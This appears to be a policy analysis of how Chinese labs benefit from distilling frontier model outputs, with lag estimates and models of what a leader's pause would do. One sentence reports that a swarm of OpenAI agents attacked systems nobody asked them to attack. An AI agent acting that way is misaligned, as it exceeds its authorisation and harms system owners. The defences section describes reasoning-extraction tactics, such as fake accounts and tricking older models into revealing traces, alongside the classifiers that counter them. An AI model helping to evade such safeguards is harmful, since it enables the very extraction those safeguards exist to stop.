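Agents may gain more from outside text than mathematics models do. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on agent tasks did little to improve a small model that had not first been trained on worked examples. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Claude's outputs had become much more valuable for training agents, because no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at such tasks. He expected this advantage to shrink within a few months.

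Leading labs also have a harder time hiding what their agents do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that when a developer uses Claude through the API, most of the file edits and tests run on the developer's own machine. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning for each action, but the developer has to see the action. A follower can train on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and then continue with its own reinforcement learning.

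### Can a student pass its teacher?

A perfect copy of a teacher would make the same mistakes and get the same score. A lab can try to do better by discarding the mistakes. If a teacher solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the lab trains a student on only those six, a student that learned perfectly would solve the problem every time. In practice the benefit may be small, since Guha and colleagues found no significant gain from removing wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can also help a student surpass its teacher, because it rewards right answers whether or not the teacher could have found them.

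None of DeepSeek's six distilled models outscored R1 on AIME 2024. The largest matched R1 on one measure. When each model's most common answer out of 64 was scored, both got 26 of the 30 questions right (86.7%).

Student models have outperformed their teachers by small margins when the same developers controlled both. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its specialist models' answers, and it scored 81.0% on instruction following, compared with 78.4% for the specialist that taught it. A commercial example is Claude Sonnet's lead over the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation.

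Kimi K3 may be an example of a model surpassing one from another lab that it learned from. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. Anthropic says Moonshot collected reasoning from its Opus models, and K3 takes on some of Opus 4.8's style when given the opening words of Opus's reasoning. If K3 did learn from Opus, it outscored the model it learned from on most of these tests; otherwise, Moonshot reached that level without Opus's help. Either result counts against the idea that a follower can't surpass the model it copies, though Moonshot chose the tests and had an interest in the outcome.

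However, passing a teacher model is easier than passing the leading model. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5, released only weeks earlier, on 12. A leader can release a better model while a follower is still training on text from the previous one. To get ahead, the follower would have to improve its models through its own research faster than the leader does.

According to the Reuters review in The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller and cheaper systems. That describes most of the projects in the documents Reuters reviewed, but it applies less well to a lab such as Moonshot, which combines distillation with its own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

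### From points to months

Policymakers want to know how many months the outputs save. Saif Khan estimates that the Chinese labs' lag could almost double without distillation. The Economist, which reported this, puts the current lag at three to six months but doesn't explain how Khan reached his figure.

He may have used a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which gives nearly the same result. As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP starts from an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. IFP then estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is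 close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI has measured.

The estimate is easier to test when expressed as compute. Suppose each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each adds 13/4, or 3.25, months. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, so the lag would double without distillation if distillation were worth as much to a follower as quadrupling its compute.

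A fourfold gain fits Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold. If Epoch's upper limit for Olmo 3, a sixfold saving, applied to the followers, distillation would be worth 8.4 months. R1's distilled models are a poor basis for an estimate because the result depends largely on the test, and Epoch found much larger savings on MATH than on GPQA Diamond. A thousandfold saving would be worth about 32 months, which would put the Chinese labs well ahead of the American ones. R1 was also much further ahead of its students than Claude is of the Chinese labs' best models, so the R1 experiments probably overstate what followers gain from Claude.

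IFP's starting compute ratio of about 16, which Rodriguez also uses, matters just as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold American advantage. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that they pay around 60% more for the same compute. The ratio between countries can differ from the ratio between leading labs, because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses. Still, the choice of ratio has a large effect on how much of the lag is left for distillation to explain.

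The next table converts three compute ratios to months, at 3.25 months per doubling, then subtracts the lag. The last column uses a lag of nine months, which is Epoch's average plus two months. ChinaTalk adds the two months because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American labs often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese labs do.

| American compute advantage | Lag expected from compute alone | Months left to explain if the lag is 7 | Months left to explain if the lag is 9 |
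|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 | None |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 | 4 |

With a fivefold advantage, compute accounts for nearly the whole lag, and distillation would have contributed almost nothing. With a sixteenfold advantage, the result is close to Khan's unless one counts the models that American labs keep to themselves. Even then, distillation doesn't necessarily explain all the remaining months. Followers also learn from published methods and buy datasets more cheaply once American labs' exclusive rights end. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and concludes that it is worth more in total than the 6.5 months from distillation. If so, the lag without drafting would be the current nine months plus more than 6.5, or over 15 months, while compute alone should produce a lag of only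 13. American labs would need some further advantage, such as better researchers, to account for the difference.

Other estimates are no firmer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* expects a lag of three to six months to grow to about nine if distillation is curbed, but it also discusses tighter chip controls, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from each. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. It notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind since early 2025 and attributes this to a regular cycle of copying and release, but a steady gap in compute would produce the same pattern. War on the Rocks calls isolating distillation's share of China's progress a "complex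 exercise".

ByteDance may be a better test than any of these calculations, since it has more resources than most Chinese labs and its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned distillation from other companies' models. According to The Economist, Zhang acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This counts against the prediction that ByteDance would stay close to rivals that still distill, but he did not say by how many months it was falling behind. The Economist adds that ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer inferior models while it becomes more self-sufficient.

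Khan's estimate will also take time to check. Suppose a Chinese lab's best model matches one that an American lab released seven months ago. If the Chinese lab then made no progress, its lag would grow by one month every month. The lag would therefore take six months to grow from seven months to 13, and longer if the lab kept improving.

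## What happened when access was cut

In 2026, ByteDance's founder told his researchers not to train on the outputs of other companies' models, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much harder to collect. These are the closest things to experiments on whether followers need frontier outputs, but neither is a clean test. ByteDance had already restricted distillation for years, and labs that lost Claude's reasoning could turn to OpenAI's models.

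### ByteDance's ban

In July, Zhang Yiming reportedly told Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, that it would not rely on distillation, even if that meant falling behind rivals for a while. TechNode (2026) cautions that the report of the meeting did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. The most detailed account comes from the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous sources familiar with the company's deliberations. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes it in English. According to Luo, Seed's researchers may distill ByteDance's own models but may not use a competitor's model, closed or open, as a teacher.

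ByteDance's rule on closed models dates from 2023. Some of its engineers had used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a small model. In April of that year, the company introduced checks on the use of OpenAI's API, and its model team then barred GPT-generated text from its training data. ByteDance later sampled its own models' outputs and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether the people preparing its data had been quietly using GPT.

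The July decision therefore mattered most for open models. Some researchers had proposed, as a compromise, that Seed distill only open models, which it could run on its own servers without creating fake accounts. Zhang refused. Seed then explicitly prohibited distilling open models, including Kimi K3, and began using technical checks to trace violations.

Reports disagree about why Zhang ruled out distillation. People close to the company told The Information that one reason was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) cites two employees at the meeting who gave the same explanation, saying that training on American models' outputs would invite new scrutiny from Washington. But Luo's sources said that TikTok carried "almost zero" weight and that Zhang wanted Seed to develop frontier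 intelligence on its own. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* quotes the Chinese news outlet The Paper, which reported that he praised "long-termism and delayed gratification" over using others' output to climb leaderboards.

The extension to open models fits Luo's explanation better, because downloading K3 doesn't require the US government's permission. However, ByteDance may have worried about K3's own alleged reliance on Claude. Whichever explanation is right, Zhang expected the ban to do some harm in the short term.

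It's hard to say how far the restraint has set ByteDance back. Shopifreaks, summarising The Information, says it left the company's language models behind those of Alibaba and other Chinese rivals. But according to Luo, ByteDance's flagship language models had little visibility on international leaderboards, so outsiders have struggled to compare them with Alibaba's or Moonshot's. The best evidence that they trail is that people inside the company thought so, and Luo describes three occasions when researchers asked for an exception to the rule.

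The first came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some Seed researchers believed they had talent and computing power comparable to DeepSeek's, yet they had no model that reasoned as well. They suspected that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs and proposed adding some to their own training. But those outputs probably didn't explain the gap, because R1-Zero reached about the same mathematics scores as R1 without any worked examples. ByteDance's failure to match R1 in mathematics therefore isn't good evidence of how much the 2023 rule held the company back.

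Researchers raised the idea again around the end of 2025, when American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls keep out of China. They argued that frontier outputs would show Seed which approaches worked, so it wouldn't have to spend scarce compute exploring all of them. Because the argument is about saving compute, one can't cleanly separate how much the ban hurt Seed from how much the chip shortage did.

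K3 prompted the third and most intense debate. Moonshot had less money and fewer chips than ByteDance but had produced a better-regarded language model. This comparison does support the view that frontier model outputs matter, because Anthropic caught Moonshot collecting Claude's reasoning and K3 can be nudged into writing like Claude. But Moonshot had also improved K3's design, which may explain some of its lead over ByteDance's Seed.

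ByteDance's record in video is some evidence against explanations that blame chips alone. According to Luo, it trained Seedance 2.0, a highly regarded video generator, on large numbers of H20s, weaker Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. Despite its chip shortage, ByteDance reached the frontier in a field where it wasn't competing against labs that had Claude to learn from. But it also has an enormous supply of video from its own apps, so this isn't a fair test.

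Beijing hasn't pushed other labs to follow ByteDance. On 1 August, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory magazine, defended distillation as a legitimate technical practice, according to AI Under Heaven.

### Anthropic's defences

On 12 October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning text, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

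KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes several defences. Anthropic now prevents older Claude models, which have weaker protections, from reading reasoning traces from recent ones, so a distiller can't pass a trace to a model that is easier to trick into revealing it. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't alter certain parts of the earlier conversation. Two classifiers screen for requests that try to extract the full reasoning, directly or indirectly.

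Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, payment methods and timing. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

The evidence for the reduction all comes from Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has confirmed them. Those measurements would miss any extraction Anthropic didn't detect. The company also doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The claim doesn't cover Claude's answers or file edits, which a follower can also train on.

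A 90% reduction, the low end of Anthropic's range, leaves ten times as much text as a 99% reduction, the high end. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's campaign held 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. If the reduction applied evenly to a campaign of that size, a lab would now get 150 to 380 billion tokens after a 90% reduction and 15 to 38 billion after a 99% reduction. Even the larger reduction could leave a determined lab with about as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, though it would have much less to choose from. If exchanges are closer to 1,000 tokens each, as the American security agencies' figures imply, a 99% reduction would leave only about 1.5 billion tokens.

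### The turn to GPT-6 Astra

In late October The Information, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. These were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the same month. The Indian Express reported that none of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

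*DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, reports that by 28 July OpenAI had shut down the accounts in the campaign it linked to Moonshot, and that it passed its findings to other developers. Within three months, Moonshot was reportedly training on the outputs of a newer OpenAI model, so blocking accounts may not have kept OpenAI's models out of reach for long.

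It is unclear whether the labs switched to Astra because Anthropic had closed off Claude. Anthropic did introduce its measures during the same weeks, but the security agencies say that DeepSeek had been collecting from several American companies since late 2024, so it may have only added Astra to its list. Followers also tend to move to the newest strong model whether or not anyone blocks the old one, as MiniMax did within 24 hours of a Claude release in an earlier campaign. Settling the question would require figures on whether collection from OpenAI rose as collection from Claude fell, and no company has published them.

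Either way, in October the followers lost much of one kind of output from one supplier, but they still had access to frontier outputs. A small change in their progress after that would be little evidence of how they would manage with none.

The report does give some idea of how quickly a follower can turn outputs into a product. According to AFP, OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 44 days before DeepSeek launched its upgrade. If six weeks is about the minimum, the first models that followers trained mostly on text collected after 12 October could have appeared in late November 2026. But V4.1-Flash is one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, and a flagship probably takes longer. Epoch AI's rough figure of three months for a training run would put the date in mid-January 2027. Some of Anthropic's measures began in late August, so a small effect could have come sooner, but labs can also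 keep using traces they saved earlier. A clear effect on followers' best models is therefore unlikely to show before 2027.

### The lag so far

Evaluators have measured the followers' lag several times since October 2025. Most of these measurements compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Chinese labs make most of the leading open models, so the gap is a fair but imperfect stand-in for the followers' lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results. The UK's AI Security Institute published the cyber comparison in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

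| Published | Evaluator | What it compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | An index of general capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
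| October 2026 | Epoch AI | An index of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lags in the last column from July onward come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew as leaders tightened access. The only evaluators who repeated a test found small changes. The lag in general capability grew from three months to four, while the cyber lag shortened. Both changes came before Anthropic's new defences.

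The gap in general capability has widened only slightly. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points on its index since January, up from its earlier figure of about 7. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in the May data, scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, almost 11 points wide. Errors that affect every model alike would cancel out in a comparison, so the gap is less uncertain than that range suggests, but a one-point change is still small.

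Converting points to months adds more uncertainty. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, yet it puts the lag at four months. The two figures needn't match, because new models arrive in jumps, but the index isn't precise enough to support a policy argument that depends on whether the lag is four months or six.

In AISI's cyber tests, followers' measured lag behind the frontier depended on the task. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but in the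 simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. If the difference is real, followers are closer to the frontier on short tasks than on work that requires sustained planning.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. CAISI's ranking matches AISI's and gives no reason to think the gap had closed.

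GLM-5.3 has since taken the lead among open models on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch published the result on 16 October, four days after Anthropic announced its defences, so it can't be used to judge their effect. It is better evidence of what a follower achieves with access, because Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Even with this alleged help, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind on Epoch's measure.

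By early November, the news was again about followers catching up. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap with the frontier had narrowed that week and that K3.1 Pro had beaten Astra on a financial research benchmark. Moonshot also claims a win over Astra on a programming test, but iXBT notes that nobody has independently confirmed the company's results. Two tests also don't measure general capability. Artificial Analysis, whose index had ranked K3 just behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, rebuilt that index at about the same time so that labs can't train on most of the test. Future scores should be more trustworthy as a result, but they will be hard to compare with scores from before the cut.

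### What else could move the lag

Even a good series of measurements from 2027 will need careful interpretation, because access to outputs isn't the only thing changing. Blackwell chips should have a larger effect as American labs train more models on them, so the lag could lengthen even if Anthropic's defences failed completely.

Measurements can also understate how far followers lag when leaders delay the public release of their best models. Those restricted models could help test whether followers depend on access to frontier outputs. AISI says that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, both in April 2026. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. If open models matched GPT-5.5 after the usual delay but took far longer to reach a similar level on the skills where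 Mythos Preview leads, that would suggest that access to outputs matters. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce either jump.

ByteDance may be most useful as a comparison for the other labs. If it obeys its own rule, it has no supply of Claude's reasoning to lose, but it faces the same chip controls as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If those three labs fall further behind the American leaders in 2027 and ByteDance does not, the loss of Claude's reasoning would be a much better explanation than the chip controls. If all four fall further behind, the chip controls are the more likely cause. The comparison requires public scores for ByteDance's language models, and it works only if the other labs have not replaced Claude with Astra.

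## What a leader's pause would do to followers

Evidence from a cut-off, when a leader closes off its models, doesn't directly show how followers would fare in a pause. In a cut-off, followers lose access to the models' outputs while the leader keeps advancing. In a pause, the leader stops advancing, and followers can keep collecting outputs unless it also stops selling its models.

### Who says followers would stall

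Some people argue that followers will stall if the leader stops, because they depend on the leader's latest work. The Economist comes close to this view in its water-skier article (also carried by the Hindustan Times), which suggests that China "might not overtake even a slowing towboat" and that this would make AI easier to regulate. AI Under Heaven says an American slowdown "may be no bad thing" as long as Chinese labs feel pressure to copy. ChinaTalk makes the milder claim that America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI.

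American officials mostly assume the opposite. President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Rodriguez, who quotes him, points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with that urgency.

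In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't want to halt training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

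Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, quotes him on this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how large a lead would matter, in which capabilities and for how long. Kevin Xu denies that followers would stall. He writes in Interconnected that hardworking students end up more capable than the teacher "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not".

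### A simple illustration

These people disagree partly about how much of a follower's progress comes from its own work. A formula can illustrate why that matters, though nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results, and the follower stays 5 points behind. At that pace, 5 points is four months. Now split the follower's progress into two parts:

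follower's gain per year = a + b × (gap to the leader)

Here a is what the follower gains from its own work, and b is how strongly it benefits from having someone ahead. That benefit includes access to frontier outputs, but also published methods, cheaper datasets and the knowledge that something can be done. For the gap to stay at 5 points, the follower must gain 15 points a year, like the leader, so b = (15 − a)/5.

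A follower with a = 7.5 has b = 1.5. While the leader is moving, the follower gains 7.5 points a year from its own work and 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 from the 5-point gap. On the day the leader stops, the follower is still gaining 15 points a year. When the gap has shrunk to 2.5 points, it gains 11.25 a year. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy and gains only 7.5 a year.

Solving the equation gives a catch-up time of ln(15/a)/b years. If a = 15, then b = 0 and the follower covers the 5 points in four months. The last two columns of the table compare a leader that stops for a year with one that continues at half speed and gains 7.5 points.

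| Follower's own progress, a | b | Draws level if the leader stops | After a year's stop | After a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 0 | After 4 months | Leads by 10 points | Leads by 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | After 5.5 months | Leads by 4 | Trails by 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | After 8 months | Leads by 1 | Trails by 2.2 |
| 0 | 3 | Never | Trails by 0.2 | Trails by 2.6 |

A follower that makes only a fifth of its progress independently takes twice as long to catch up as a fully independent one, and its lead over the paused leader at the end of the year is a tenth as large. Independent progress therefore matters most after the follower has caught up. Until then, even a heavily dependent follower moves quickly because it can learn from the leader's existing work. A follower that can't advance alone never passes the leader, but it still closes almost the whole gap within a year.

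Amodei's limit matches the top row, where the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader at all. In every other row, the leader can pause for more than four months before losing its four-month lead. Anthropic says that Chinese labs' advances depend in significant part on American models. If that is right, Amodei's limit is stricter than it needs to be, though he may still prefer a limit that holds even if Anthropic has overestimated the dependence.

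The two kinds of gap that scaling01 distinguishes are also equal in the top row, so confusing them there does no harm. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Evaluators measure the backward-looking gap, which is four months in every row. The effect of a pause depends on the forward-looking gap, which is four months in the top row, eight in the third, and infinite in the last.

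The half-speed column is closer to what Amodei proposes. A follower can overtake a moving leader only if its own progress outpaces the leader's reduced speed, so a leader at half speed stays ahead of any follower whose a is 7.5 or less. The Economist's "slowing towboat" is therefore a safer claim than saying followers would stall if the boat stopped.

A longer lag gives the leader more time. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, with a range of 4 to 14. The times in the table grow in proportion to the starting gap, so a seven-month lag would raise them from 4, 5.5 and 8 months to 7, about 10 and 14 months.

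We can't tell from the lag which row is right, because all four followers stay exactly 5 points behind while the leader keeps moving and differ only once it slows or stops. We can't tell from R1-Zero either, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were possible.

### Closing access without pausing

If the leader keeps moving but halves b, the steady gap doubles to 10 points, or eight months, whenever a is below 15. Saif Khan expects roughly this from ending distillation, so in this formula his estimate implies that distillation makes up about half of b. The gap would widen gradually, from 5 points to 7.6 after a year if a = 7.5, or to 8.5 if a = 3.

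If b fell to zero, the gap would keep growing by 15 − a points a year, which is 7.5 points for one of these followers and 12 for the other. Ending distillation alone wouldn't bring b to zero, because followers could still read papers and learn from what leaders release. For a follower with a = 15, closing access would change nothing.

A leader that closes access and later pauses gains more than one that does both on the same day:

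| | Draws level if a = 7.5 | Draws level if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| Halve b on the day the pause begins | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| Halve b, wait until the gap reaches 10 points, then pause | 11 months | 16 months |

This helps explain why Amodei wants both for America to slow down and for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" (also quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between these aims. In the illustration, the two aims are compatible if the restrictions come first, but the gap takes years to get close to its new level, and Amodei wants to slow down now.

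Politicians may also never consider the lead large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks much of the resistance comes from a general fear of losing to China, which a better benchmark score wouldn't remove.

### Different kinds of pause

In the first table, leaders stop training but keep selling their existing models, so followers can still collect answers and their researchers can still use the models to write code. If leaders also stopped selling, and followers had no saved text or published methods to use, b would be zero and a follower would have to cover the 5 points alone. That would take 8 months if a = 7.5 and 20 months if a = 3. Leaders would lose their income if they stopped selling, so it is hard to imagine them doing it for long.

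Leaders could instead keep training but hold back new releases. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before, but thinks American regulation may be heading this way. Followers would catch up with the best public models just as in the table, while the leaders' private models kept improving. After a year without releases, a follower with a = 7.5 would be 4 points ahead of anything on sale in America and 11 points behind the best American model. A follower with a = 3 would be 14 points behind that model, and only a fully independent follower would still be 5 points behind it.

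ChinaTalk likewise expects release delays to preserve the true gap, and perhaps widen it, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. But measurements based on public releases would show America losing its lead. Customers would have a real reason to switch, and officials who follow the public rankings might demand an end to the policy while it was working. Holding back releases also wouldn't protect anyone from an accident with a model inside the lab.

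One lab stopping alone would probably have little effect on followers. They could use the next-best lab's outputs, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did with GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to collect. The pause would mostly hurt the lab that stopped. Amodei's plan reflects this, since Anthropic commits by itself only to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Limits on the speed of progress depend on coordination between companies, and some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

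A government could also restrict the inputs leading labs use to develop models, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research. IFP estimates that each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. American labs could give up half their compute and still have eight times as much as Chinese labs. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would shorten the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

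Some "pacing" proposals might not slow the leader below its present speed. IFP would have the government set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage any lab that crosses one to move people and chips into safety work or new applications. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. If so, followers would face an accelerating leader, and the first table wouldn't apply.

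### What could change a follower's own progress

The illustration keeps a fixed, but a pause could itself change it, and so could other policies that governments adopt at the same time.

Computing power is the most obvious influence. According to Rodriguez, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The United States can therefore slow followers' own work without restricting distillation. This may already be happening. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after Washington tightened its rules on renting them out.

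A pause could also help followers by getting them more chips. Rodriguez says American customers are currently short of chips and buy those that don't go to China. Labs that had stopped training would need fewer, which would give sellers a stronger reason to lobby for looser export controls. If more chips reached Chinese data centres as a result, the pause would raise *a* when it mattered most.

China's other advantages would probably change little within a year or two. Qian argues that abundant electricity can't make up for missing chips, and that Chinese researchers aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But she says one attraction of the American labs is the chance to work at the frontier, and a long pause would weaken it. Chinese chipmaking changes even more slowly.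 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up over about ten years.

Automated AI research could make a much larger difference, but its effect is harder to predict. It should favour leaders while they keep working. Epoch AI points out that they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same. Leaders would give up that advantage if they paused such work, while followers approached the level at which the leaders' models had become useful as researchers. If a follower with a = 3 drew level after eight months and its own models then raised a to 15, it would end the year about 5 points ahead instead of 1.

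Sources disagree about whether automation has had effects of this size yet. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since the summer. IFP finds the evidence mixed because Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Followers might also struggle to use the technique. Chinese researchers quoted by The Economist suggest that self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have. AI Under Heaven warns that a Chinese lab could instead distill a self-improving model and never need to copy America again.

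A pause could cut off the supply of new published ideas, which would lower a. Followers build on other people's discoveries, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models. A follower that had caught up would have to find the next such idea itself, with less compute for experiments. But followers would first have a backlog of published methods to use, and leaders' researchers might publish more if they had less to gain from secrecy. The loss would probably appear late in a one-year pause, if at all.

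The supply of training tasks might change sooner. American labs commission datasets and training environments that Chinese labs later buy at a discount. If American labs stopped commissioning them, the suppliers would either make fewer or look for new customers. Chinese labs would be the obvious customers unless the US government banned the sales.

Followers might also try harder. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the AI race as a game between two players. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. According to the newspaper, the way to avoid this outcome is for the laggard to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and reducing its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect.

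There is little sign that Beijing would stop if American labs paused. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the American companies' proposal an attempt to blunt China's advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control. If China joined a pause, the size of the lead would matter much less.
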